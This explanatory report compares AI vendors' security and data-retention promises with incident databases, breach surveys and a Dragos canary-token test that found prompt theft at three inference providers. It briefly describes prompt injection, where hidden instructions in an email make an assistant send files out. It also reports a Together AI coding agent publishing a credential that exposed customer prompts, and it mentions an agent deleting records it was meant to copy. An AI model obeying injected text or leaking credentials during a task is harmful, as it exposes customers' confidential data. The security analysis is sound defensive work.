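# How AI vendors' security assurances compare with the record of incidents in enterprises

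## What do AI vendors promise about security?

A business that uses artificial intelligence (AI) usually hands confidential material, such as customer records, contracts and staff email, to another company's software. Vendors therefore publish assurances, which are statements, contract terms and certificates meant to persuade buyers that a product is secure. These vendors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Microsoft and Google, which have built the assistants Copilot and Gemini into their existing office software; Salesforce, which mainly sells software for keeping customer records; and Amazon, through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). To compare their promises with what has gone wrong, we first need to know what each company has promised, to whom, and on what conditions.

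### How a business buys AI, and who holds its data

The simplest AI product to buy is a chat assistant. Employees sign in and type questions, called prompts. The vendor's servers run a large language model, a program that generates text, and send back a response. The vendor then holds the prompts, the responses and any files that employees upload. The employer can see them too. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may access, share and remove what their colleagues write. The protections depend on the account. Microsoft applies its business protections to Copilot Chat when a user signs in with a work or school account, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not extend to consumer products such as Claude.ai. If an employee pastes a contract into a personal account, the employer's agreement does not cover it. AI tools that employees use without approval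 are called shadow AI.

A company that writes its own software can instead rent a model through a programming interface (API), which lets its program send prompts to the vendor and receive responses directly. The firm that runs the model on its servers, called the inference provider, may not be the firm that built it. For example, a business can rent Claude through Google's cloud. In its terms for that arrangement, Anthropic (2024) expected to receive only usage data, such as volume, and no customer content. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, Amazon promises that Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, never shares prompts or responses with the models' makers.

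An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions through tools, such as changing files or sending messages. Salesforce sells one called Agentforce, which can look up a customer's record and list similar accounts. The data may pass through two companies, because Salesforce holds the records but another firm may run the model that reads them. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* contrasts models from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud, which run outside Salesforce's network, with a Claude model that Salesforce planned to host inside it.

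Vendors also add AI to software that businesses already use. Gemini is now part of Gmail, Docs, Drive and Meet, and Google has added Workspace Intelligence, which searches a company's email, files, calendar and chat for material relevant to a request. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026), these sources are on by default, and an administrator's changes can take up to 48 hours to take effect. For Copilot, Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection* makes Microsoft a data processor, a firm that handles data on its customer's instructions. When Copilot searches the web, Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from the query, but it then handles the query as an independent controller, under a different agreement.

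In all these arrangements, the vendor secures the service and the customer secures its own configuration and access, a division called shared responsibility. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic's also leaves the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose. Salesforce tells developers on its *Trust Layer* page that they are "ultimately responsible" for any generated response they share with their own customers. If an assistant reveals a payroll file that someone left open to the whole company, the vendor can fairly reply that its product worked as described.

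### Six kinds of assurance

The promises concern data handling, access rules, filters against attacks, limits on agents, suppliers and independent checks.

The most common promise about data handling is not to train models on what customers submit. Under its contract, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services." OpenAI makes the same promise "by default", because customers can opt in to sharing. Microsoft promises not to train "foundation models" on customer data. In *Microsoft 365 CoPilot Privacy Policy*, a thread on Microsoft's site, Eeeo334 (2026) asked whether the company might be training secondary models instead. An AI-written answer took "foundation models" to mean the large models that power Copilot.

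Vendors make separate promises about training and storage. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a vendor promises not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, but this is rarely the default. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and customers need its approval for ZDR. Google keeps Gemini app conversations for 18 months unless an administrator chooses 3 or 36 months, and for up to 72 hours even when history is off.

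Microsoft promises that Copilot "respects your identity model and permissions", so employees cannot use it to read anything they could not otherwise open. Google promises the same of Gemini. Google's data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which are software rules that stop labelled or sensitive data from going where it should not, also cover text that Gemini writes into an email or document. Gemini Notebook, Google's research tool, is not connected to Google's DLP, and when a user loads a file into it, Google makes a new copy to which the company's file-sharing settings do not apply.

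Filters are meant to deal with hostile input, above all prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as an email. A guardrail is a filter or rule added around a model to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Under the heading "You're protected against AI security and copyright risks", Microsoft writes only that "we help safeguard" against prompt injections and harmful content. Google says Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action, then either warns the user and leaves out the suspect content or blocks the action. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon claims to help customers "block up to 88%" of harmful text and image content.

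For agents, Salesforce relies on "user-defined guardrails and data access controls", which means that the customer sets the limits and Salesforce provides the tools to enforce them. Salesforce also used to mask data by replacing personal details in prompts with realistic fictional ones before they reached a model. It switched this off for Agentforce because masking slowed the agents down and hid details they needed, and many customers had reported less accurate answers. The decision was sensible, but Salesforce's marketing doesn't fully reflect the change. In a training unit called *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, Salesforce describes AI that draws on customer data "without introducing potential security risks", then later notes that masking is "currently disabled for agents".

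AI vendors also rely on promises from their suppliers. Salesforce has agreements with model companies such as OpenAI that include "commitments for zero data retention", so Salesforce customers depend on a contract they are not party to. Some Copilot features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint run on Anthropic's models. Microsoft binds Anthropic to Microsoft's data protection terms as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customer data on its behalf. But that processing takes place outside the EU Data Boundary, the region within which Microsoft otherwise undertakes to keep European customers' data. The terms for connected tools are looser still. When a customer links a model to an outside tool server, OpenAI leaves data retention to that server's own policy.

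The last kind of assurance is an independent check. OpenAI reports that it "successfully completed a SOC 2 audit", in which an auditor reports on whether a service company's controls meet set criteria. Google lists SOC reports and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. These checks cover how a company runs its controls, not how its product fares under attack. Google says that Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Chrome have no ISO or SOC coverage.

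### What makes a promise testable

Google advertises "enterprise-grade security" for Gemini, and Amazon does the same for Bedrock. Neither company defines the phrase, and there is no standard grade to check it against, so no incident could show that a product had failed to meet it.

Customers can test Google's promise that Gemini will not show users Workspace content they don't have permission to open. An administrator can put a distinctive sentence in a file, withhold the file from a colleague's account, and have the colleague ask Gemini about it. If Gemini returns the sentence, Google has broken its promise. The test is possible because the promise defines which content it covers and allows Gemini to reveal none of it. A fully testable promise also lists its exceptions and states what the customer gets if the vendor falls short.

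OpenAI supplies most of this for ZDR. It lists its endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends each type of request, and marks which ones qualify. Ordinary chat requests do. Stored conversations, uploaded files, agents and batch jobs do not, and OpenAI may keep their data even for a customer with ZDR switched on. The exceptions are there as well:

- If a scanner flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review.
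- Encrypted fragments of a prompt may stay on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours, to speed up later requests.
- OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice.

A buyer who reads this knows exactly what the company has promised, but checking it is harder because customers cannot look inside the vendor's servers. One partial method is a canary token, a unique fake secret that alerts its owner when someone uses it. An alert from a token planted in a prompt means somebody has read the prompt, but the absence of an alert proves little, since the prompt may have been stored without anyone reading it.

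Amazon's 88% claim is harder to test than it looks. Because the figure is "up to" 88%, a customer who measures 40% has not disproved it. AWS names no test set beside the figure, and customers choose the filter's thresholds, which changes how much it blocks. AWS also describes the figure inconsistently. On its product page, it says the filter blocks up to 88% of harmful content, but on its news blog it gives the filter "up to 88% accuracy". These are different measures. If 100 of 1,000 images are harmful, a filter that blocks every image stops all the harmful ones but is only 10% accurate, while a filter that blocks nothing is 90% accurate.

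The 88% figure covers only the detection of toxic text and images, such as hate speech and violence. Guardrails can also filter prompt attacks, but the figure doesn't measure how well. For that, a buyer would want the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters also skip reasoning content, the passages in which some models work through a problem before they answer. The figure dates from at least March 2025, when AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025) summarised the launch announcement that included it, and Amazon was still using it in August 2026.

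### OpenAI's promise and its contract

Remedies depend mostly on the contract, and this is where marketing and legal text differ. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises, without exception, that an organisation's data "always remains confidential, secure, and entirely owned by you".

In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI committed to following a set of security measures, which it could update. If an update materially weakened them, the customer had five business days to cancel. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but otherwise supplied them "as is", with no guarantee that it would correct defects. It told customers that beta features had not gone through the same security measures and auditing, and it accepted no liability for those features.

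Two clauses limit what a customer can recover from OpenAI after a breach. The first bars claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, unless OpenAI has breached its security measures or its duty of confidentiality. The second caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Gross negligence or wilful misconduct lifts this cap, but a security failure alone does not. If a firm pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million in business because OpenAI breached its security measures, it may claim for the lost business but can recover at most $200,000.

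A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Extracts in its *OpenAI business terms* show that the agreement still had the general bar on indirect losses in August 2026.

Other vendors set similar limits. Anthropic also supplies its services "as is" and limits liability to twelve months' fees. Its terms are stricter in one respect, since they exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, even when confidentiality is breached. Google's October 2024 terms also capped liability for paid Workspace services at a year's fees, and for free ones at $5,000, according to TechIssuesToday's *Google updates Workspace terms with new liability cap*. For features labelled "Preview" or "Beta", Google's cap is $25,000 or the ordinary limit, whichever is lower. Google may also use data that customers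 put through those features to develop and improve its products, so its data promises can be weaker for them.

All of this determines who pays for a breach but doesn't make one more likely. The customer nearly always pays for losses beyond a year's fees.

### Incidents, disclosures and misuse

Incidents and vulnerability disclosures both help show whether vendors keep these promises. An incident is an event in which an AI system was involved in actual harm, loss or unauthorised access. A vulnerability disclosure reports a weakness that could be exploited, whether or not anyone has exploited it. One sound disclosure is enough to refute an absolute promise, such as Google's that Gemini does not open content the user cannot open, but it doesn't show how many customers were affected. An incident shows that someone was affected, but its cause may be unclear because, under shared responsibility,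 the fault can lie in the customer's own settings.

Counts of "AI security incidents" often mix three different things. In the first, an attacker targets the AI system itself, for example by hiding instructions in an email so that the assistant summarising the inbox sends files out. In the second, the system malfunctions without any attacker, as when an agent deletes records it was supposed to copy. In the third, criminals use AI against ordinary systems, for example by having a chatbot write the fraudulent email that fools an accounts clerk. This kind of fraud may well be the bigger problem for many companies, but the clerk's employer may never have bought an AI product, and no AI vendor promised it anything. Only the first two kinds of incident can therefore show whether a vendor kept its promises.

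## What do incident databases and breach surveys count, and what do they miss?

No public register records how often AI products fail their business customers. The available figures come from incident databases and breach surveys. Incident databases mostly collect published accounts of AI systems causing any kind of trouble. Breach surveys cover companies that have already suffered a breach, and the firms that publish them also sell security services. Neither sorts its cases by what a vendor had promised, so the totals could rise whether or not vendors are keeping their promises.

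### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Several articles often cover one event, so the database holds far more reports than incidents. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May 2026. McGregor directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the database.

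The better-known yearly totals count incidents and are published in the AI Index, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) put the total for 2024 at 233, 56.4% more than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, up another 55%. These totals change after publication because the editors keep adding older cases, and they depend on how much the editors can collect. RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026), a blog post by a security consultancy, attributes a dip in 2022 to limits on collection rather than fewer incidents.

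*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. This includes unproven allegations and near misses, such as a self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody. Few entries appear to involve a business tool leaking its customer's data. RockCyber counted 37 incidents added in June 2024, of which nine involved disinformation or deepfakes and five were privacy violations. Stanford HAI illustrates the 2025 total with a chatbot's antisemitic posts, romance scams that used deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake shopping websites, none of which involved a company's data leaking from an AI product it had bought.

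What counts as one incident is also unclear. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. Widely used products raise the same problem, because a single fault can recur thousands of times with no detail to tell the cases apart. A flaw in an office assistant that exposed files at fifty companies might enter the database once, several times, or not at all if no journalist wrote about it.

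MIT's AI Incident Tracker labels reports from the AI Incident Database but adds no new cases. A language model pipeline, built and run by a firm called Arcola AI, sorts the reports by cause, harm and type of risk, and MIT publishes the results. The pipeline classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, nearly all of it fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Much of the database therefore covers criminals using AI against the public, which is of little help to a corporate buyer assessing its own vendor. MIT says the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but warns that voluntary reporting skews the underlying sample. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, agreement between them does not confirm the findings of either.

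The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, built the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* to run without human submissions. Its software scans news in many languages, groups articles about the same event, and writes the summaries and labels. The monitor's totals are therefore much larger. Stanford HAI reports that the monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 entries, including hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so.

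For example, this total included nine entries dated December 2, 2026 at the time. The software had labelled six of them hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI might wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. The three it labelled incidents were two copyright disputes and a hacking campaign in which attackers used an AI tool to break into ordinary Linux servers. The sample is tiny, but none of the entries describes an AI product failing a business that had bought it.

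Some entries are based on publicity from companies with something to sell. The OECD monitor's software created the entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* from research announced by Rubrik, a data security company, which warned that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they were learning to control them. The entry is correctly labeled a hazard, with an explanation that the article reports no actual harm. Users can filter hazards out, but anyone who quotes the full total as a count of AI failures is including entries like this one.

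MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, started a scheme in 2024 through which organisations can report AI incidents in confidence. It shares anonymised accounts with a group of participants. Confidentiality should bring in cases that companies would never tell a journalist about, but it also means that outsiders cannot count the cases, check them or learn which vendor's product was involved.

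### IBM's survey of breached companies

Breach surveys collect data from organisations that have been breached. The best-known is the *Cost of a Data Breach* report, which IBM funds, analyses and publishes, with fieldwork by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to IBM (2026), the latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions. The breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records (Security Management, *Threat Actors Embrace AI*, 2026), so the survey leaves out the smallest and largest breaches.

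IBM's headline finding for 2026 was that AI had enabled one in four malicious breaches, mostly through deepfake impersonation and malicious software. No AI vendor had promised these victims anything, so the share of organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application is more relevant. That share rose from 13% of 600 organisations (78) in IBM (2025) to about 21% of 602 (roughly 126) in 2026.

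That 21% comes from a sample of organisations that had all suffered a breach of some kind, so it isn't the chance that a company using AI will have its AI breached. The consultancy McKinsey, whose survey also includes companies without a breach, got a much lower number. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the business leaders it asked said their organisation had experienced an AI incident, Stanford HAI reports. The two surveys define incidents differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But McKinsey's figure stayed flat in a year when the AI Incident Database's total rose by more than half. Among the organisations that did report incidents, the share reporting three to five grew from 30% to 50%.

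Even the rise in IBM's figures from 13% to 21% may partly reflect companies getting better at noticing breaches. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations told Ponemon that they did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems. If all of them had suffered such a breach, which is unlikely, the true figure for 2025 would already have been 21%.

The sample also limits what the figures can show. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's analysis of the report, lists the weaknesses that Ponemon acknowledges. The researchers chose participants by judgement, not at random, so margins of error do not apply. They believe their selection favours companies with mature security programmes, and they did not test whether companies that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. Each year's report covers a new set of companies, so the series cannot track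 any one company's progress.

In 2026, IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, such as role-based permissions and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password. The figure was 97% in 2025. Both percentages are based on small groups. About two organisations with such controls had an AI breach in 2025, and about ten did in 2026.

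### The missing base rate

The 92% figure alone can't show whether missing access controls cause AI breaches, because we also need to know how many companies without an AI breach lacked them. If nearly every company lacks these controls, nearly every breached company will lack them too, whether or not the controls make any difference. IBM's 2025 announcement made a similar claim, that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached".

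Epidemiologists face this problem when they study patients who already have a disease, and they use the odds ratio to deal with it. The odds of lacking controls are the share of companies without controls divided by the share with them. Among companies with an AI breach, the odds are 92 ÷ 8, or 11.5. The odds ratio divides this by the same odds for all other companies:

- If 90% of other companies lack controls, their odds are 90 ÷ 10 = 9, and the odds ratio is 11.5 ÷ 9, or about 1.3.
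- If 50% of them do, their odds are 50 ÷ 50 = 1, and the odds ratio is 11.5.

When breaches are rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times as likely a breach is without controls as with them. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, 100 suffer an AI breach, and 92 of those 100 have no controls.

| Share of other companies lacking controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls | Odds ratio |
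| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.97% | 1.59% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1.02% | 0.80% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1.31% | 0.27% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 1.82% | 0.16% | 11.5 |

The same 92% could arise whether access controls cut the risk by nine-tenths, barely change it, or even seem to raise it.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives a partial base rate, reporting that only 40% of all the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data. If the other 60% had none, about 361 organisations lacked controls, and about 116 of those had an AI breach. The remaining 245 or so make up 51% of the 476 organisations that had no AI breach. The odds ratio is then roughly 11, near the top of the range.

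This is the best estimate the published figures allow, and it favours IBM's conclusion, but it is rough. Ponemon's interviewers may have asked about controls in two different ways, since one figure concerns "proper" controls and the other any controls at all. A security manager whose AI system has just been breached is also more likely to admit that its controls were not proper, which would inflate the ratio. The 60% may include companies that hardly use AI and so have little AI to protect or breach, which would lower the ratio. The survey covers only breached companies, so the comparison group consists of companies that suffered some other breach. Companies with no breach at all might well have better controls.

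A high odds ratio would not prove causation either. Companies that put multifactor authentication on their AI systems probably do many other things well. IBM's study doesn't control for the maturity of a company's security programme, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

### Verizon's collection of breaches

Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, has published its *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 19 years. The report is based on case records, not a survey of companies. Almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers, send anonymised records, which Verizon's analysts convert to a common format. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. An incident counts as a breach only if disclosure of data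 to someone unauthorised is confirmed, so the breach count excludes leaks that nobody can confirm.

The size of this collection is a poor measure of how many breaches occur. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to Security Management (2025), and the rise of more than 80% in one year may be due in large part to how many cases the contributors supplied. Verizon's analysts wrote in the *Non-committal disclaimer*, a methodological note to the 2023 edition, that "it is clear that we conduct biased sampling". Reporting rules also affect the data. In the 2026 edition, 1,252 of 1,302 incidents at schools and universities were confirmed breaches, compared with 1,300 of 3,809 in finance and insurance. Verizon's analysts warn that such gaps between industries can reflect differences in what organisations must report.

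Verizon's most relevant finding for AI buyers is that third parties, such as suppliers of software and services, had some involvement in 48% of breaches. That share was 60% higher than the year before, which implies about 30% in the previous edition. It ranged from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing. Verizon doesn't say how many of these third parties were AI vendors, so the figure shows that depending on suppliers is risky in general, but not whether AI suppliers are more or less risky than others.

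Verizon has misdescribed its best-known AI figure. In its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon said that employee use of unapproved shadow AI had "tripled to 45%". According to its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), however, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on their work devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. The figure therefore includes employees who regularly use their company's licensed Copilot and no unapproved tools.

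Verizon also published a figure that comes closer to measuring unapproved use. It found that 67% of people who used AI services on work devices did so through accounts that did not belong to their employer, down slightly from the year before. If the same proportion holds among regular users, about 30% of employees (0.67 × 45%) regularly use AI through a personal or other outside account. Vendors' business protections don't cover those accounts. So unapproved use probably did grow a great deal, but it started and ended at lower levels than the press release claimed.

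Shadow AI became the third most common careless action by insiders in Verizon's data loss prevention records, and its share rose fourfold. Employees sent source code to AI tools more often than any other type of material. In IBM's survey, incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of breached organisations in 2026, up from 20% a year earlier, ComplexDiscovery reports. These cases are a poor test of vendors' security, since the employee may have given the data to a service that worked as its consumer terms describe.

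### Do customers' mistakes explain most breaches?

Under shared responsibility, vendors can attribute many incidents to the customer's configuration. IBM argues more generally that many AI-related breaches stemmed from weaknesses in companies' own environments "rather than flaws inherent to a specific model". Besides the 92%, its evidence is that incident rates were similar whether organisations used open-source models or a vendor's product, and that the usual causes were familiar ones, such as misconfigured cloud services.

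This argument has some merit. People who told Ponemon's interviewers that their organisations lacked access controls were admitting a failure that companies have little reason to invent. An attacker who finds an AI system without a second login check will also plausibly exploit that gap. In Verizon's data, companies neglected basic maintenance too, fully fixing only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the median fix took 43 days.

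But the details do not support the claim that customers' mistakes explain *most* AI breaches. According to IBM, the two most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, each at 27%. A misconfigured cloud account is usually the customer's fault, but a compromised plug-in often belongs to somebody else. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that IBM's 2025 edition classed compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins as supply-chain compromise, which was then the leading cause of AI incidents at 30%. The 2026 announcement describes the same kind of failure as a weakness in "surrounding systems", which makes it sound more like the customer's responsibility.

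Access controls would also not have prevented every breach in which they were missing. They limit who can log in and what that person can open, but they don't stop prompt injection, because an employee whose assistant reads a hostile email is an authorised user. Customers can limit the damage with narrower permissions, but the weakness is in the product. Prompt injection was among the costliest types of AI incident in IBM's study, at an average of $5.89 million, although that average comes from a subset of about 126 organisations.

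The similar rates for open-source and vendor deployments are not reliable evidence of whether vendor security reduces incidents. Organisations that run open-source models may have stronger technical teams. Every organisation in the sample had also suffered a breach, so the sample excluded companies whose vendors had protected them well. These limits weaken IBM's interpretation that what matters is how an organisation runs its AI. They also weaken the conclusion a buyer might reasonably draw, that paying a vendor for "enterprise-grade security" had brought no measurable reduction in incidents.

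Verizon's cases cover all kinds of breach, not only those involving AI, and they suggest that suppliers and customers often share the fault. Attackers exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse. In these breaches, a supplier wrote the flawed software and the customer may have been slow to install the fix. Verizon's Miscellaneous Errors category, which covers accidents such as sending data to the wrong person, accounted for only 8% of breaches. That is a minimum for customers' mistakes, since an attacker may also exploit a bad setting. Suppliers make the same mistakes. Only 23% of third-party organisations fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts, one of the controls that IBM's breached customers lacked. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions found.

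IBM has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, because it sells the kinds of identity, encryption and security automation products that its findings favour, and it also builds AI models. Both businesses benefit when breaches are attributed to customers' poor access control. This doesn't make the data wrong, and the rough odds ratio of 11 gives some independent reason to think that controls help. The data show that companies which suffered AI breaches had usually left their AI systems poorly protected. They don't show how often better protection would have prevented the breach, or how often the vendor's product would have failed anyway.

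### Why no vendor has an incident rate

A buyer choosing between two AI vendors can't use any of these sources to compare the vendors' incidents per thousand customers, because calculating that rate requires both a reliable count of incidents and a measure of how much people use the product.

IBM and Verizon anonymise the cases in their breach reports, and neither publishes figures by AI vendor. The AI Incident Database names companies, but it draws on press coverage, which favours famous ones, and Stanford HAI notes that the database also favours English-language media. Many incidents never become public. McGregor observes that the data that would make AI products safer could also expose their makers to product liability claims, which gives companies a reason not to share it. Other incidents go unnoticed, as when a vendor stores prompts that it had promised to delete.

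The databases and surveys also don't measure how much each vendor's products are used. If a database listed 20 incidents for a vendor with 100,000 business customers and five for a vendor with 10,000, the first would have four times as many incidents but fewer per thousand customers (0.2 against 0.5). Customer numbers are still a crude measure, because a company with ten licences for a chat assistant runs much less risk than one whose agents process every invoice. The number of prompts or agent actions would be better. Vendors hold these figures, but none of the databases or surveys collects them.

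McGregor uses self-driving cars to explain the same problem. Total harm can rise because people drive these cars more, even while each mile becomes safer. Regulators can separate the two effects when they know how many miles the cars have travelled. No equivalent measure exists for office assistants or coding agents, so the jump from 233 to 362 incidents cannot show whether AI became more dangerous in 2025, when use was also growing quickly. As a crude correction, the OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. News coverage is a poor stand-in for use, though, since journalists may just be writing more about AI company finances.

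Mandatory reporting, such as the EU AI Act's rules for serious incidents, could improve the counts. It would not supply the number of deployments.

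## Do prompts stay private when a vendor promises not to keep them?

In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos published a field test of AI vendors' privacy promises. It had planted fake secrets in about two million prompts and waited for somebody to use them. Dragos found that prompts leaked in three ways. Some vendors appeared to break their promises. Attackers breached other vendors and could take prompts whether or not the vendor was deleting them on time. Some prompts had never been covered by a privacy promise.

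### What "no training" and "zero data retention" cover

A vendor that promises not to train on customers' data may still store a prompt, let staff read it during an abuse investigation, send it to a subprocessor or hand it over to a court. Zero data retention (ZDR) gives more protection, because a vendor can hardly train on text it has not kept. But ZDR has exceptions, such as the flagged images that OpenAI keeps for review.

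ZDR also doesn't protect a prompt while the vendor is processing it. The server needs the prompt in readable form to answer it, so anyone who controls the server at that moment can copy it.

| What happens to the prompt | No-training promise | ZDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor trains a model on it | Forbids this | Leaves nothing to train on |
| The vendor logs it for 30 days to detect abuse | Allows this | Forbids this, apart from stated exceptions |
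| A security tool copies part of it into a log | Allows this | Depends on the exceptions |
| A court orders the vendor to preserve its logs | Gives no protection | Leaves nothing to preserve |
| The vendor forwards it to another company | Depends on that company's terms | Depends on that company's terms |
| An intruder copies it as it arrives | Gives no protection | Gives no protection |

### How many companies see a request

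The last two rows matter most when a customer buys through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers one API for models that many inference providers run. Suppose a law firm's software sends OpenRouter a contract to summarize. OpenRouter chooses a provider and forwards the request. The provider runs the model or passes the request to another company that does, and the summary returns by the same route. Encryption protects the text between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival, so every one of them can read the contract and the summary.

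On OpenRouter, a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) flag tells OpenRouter to send requests only to endpoints it has classed as ZDR, where an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. The flag cannot make a provider delete anything. By default, OpenRouter also allows providers that may store data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community on a privacy news site, reports that turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not providers that keep them. A customer could easily mistake that setting for ZDR.

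Zero data retention (ZDR) through a router is weaker than the ZDR that OpenAI grants its own API customers, because OpenAI makes the promise and runs the model. A router's customers rely on its list of which providers honor ZDR.

### How Dragos marked its prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test by Dragos, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore. From July to November 2026, the team sent widely used AI services prompts containing bait, which included web links, keys to empty AWS accounts, passwords for test servers and references to private code repositories. Each of these secrets was a canary token, a decoy that alerts its owner when someone uses it. Each went into one prompt to one provider, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

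Dragos can trace a leak because it uses each secret, such as an AWS key, only once. If a stranger later tries the key, Dragos can look up in its records which provider received it, when, and whether the request carried a privacy flag. Nobody could plausibly guess such a key. Dragos could have leaked the keys itself, but that would probably have exposed keys meant for many providers, and the keys stolen in the largest breach had all gone to one provider during a few short windows.

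A token does not always identify the company responsible, though. If the provider forwards a request, any company along that route could be responsible, and the researchers need other evidence to narrow it down.

Theft is the only sensible explanation for a login attempt with a planted key. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because a search tool or security scanner may open links automatically. The test can confirm leaks, but the absence of an alert doesn't show that a provider has had none.

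### Three providers with intruders inside

Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, since secrets from both were found in use on the same rented server. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the fake ones used as bait, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied both. This is an inference, but the attackers would have had little reason to copy only the fake requests.

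*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, and they also searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attackers must therefore have been copying traffic where it first entered the provider's systems, so deleting every prompt immediately would not have prevented the theft. Moore said that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

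In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried ZDR flags. Either those providers had stored prompts they should have deleted, or the attackers copied the prompts in transit. The flags alone do not show which happened.

Moore's comment is right about traffic that an attacker is watching live, but ZDR still limits what the attacker can take from before the break-in. Suppose a provider keeps prompts for *r* days, and an intruder who can read both the logs and the incoming traffic stays for *d* days. The intruder gets *r* + *d* days of prompts, and ZDR reduces *r* to zero:

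- If the intruder stays for one day, 30-day logs mean a loss of 31 days of prompts, while ZDR cuts the loss to one day.
- If the intruder stays for 120 days, the loss is 150 days of prompts without ZDR and 120 with it, so ZDR prevents only a fifth of it.

ZDR is worth most at a provider that notices intruders quickly, and none of these three noticed.

### What the breached companies said

Dragos did not name the three. Together AI, which runs openly available models for other businesses, published its own notice on November 21, *Security event* (2026), telling customers that the incident involved some prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives the company's explanation. Together had collected samples of requests to three models, mostly on four days between June 24 and July 14, for routine software testing, and stored them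 in a private online repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential that opened the repository. Automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed the change, but somebody had already used the credential to download the samples.

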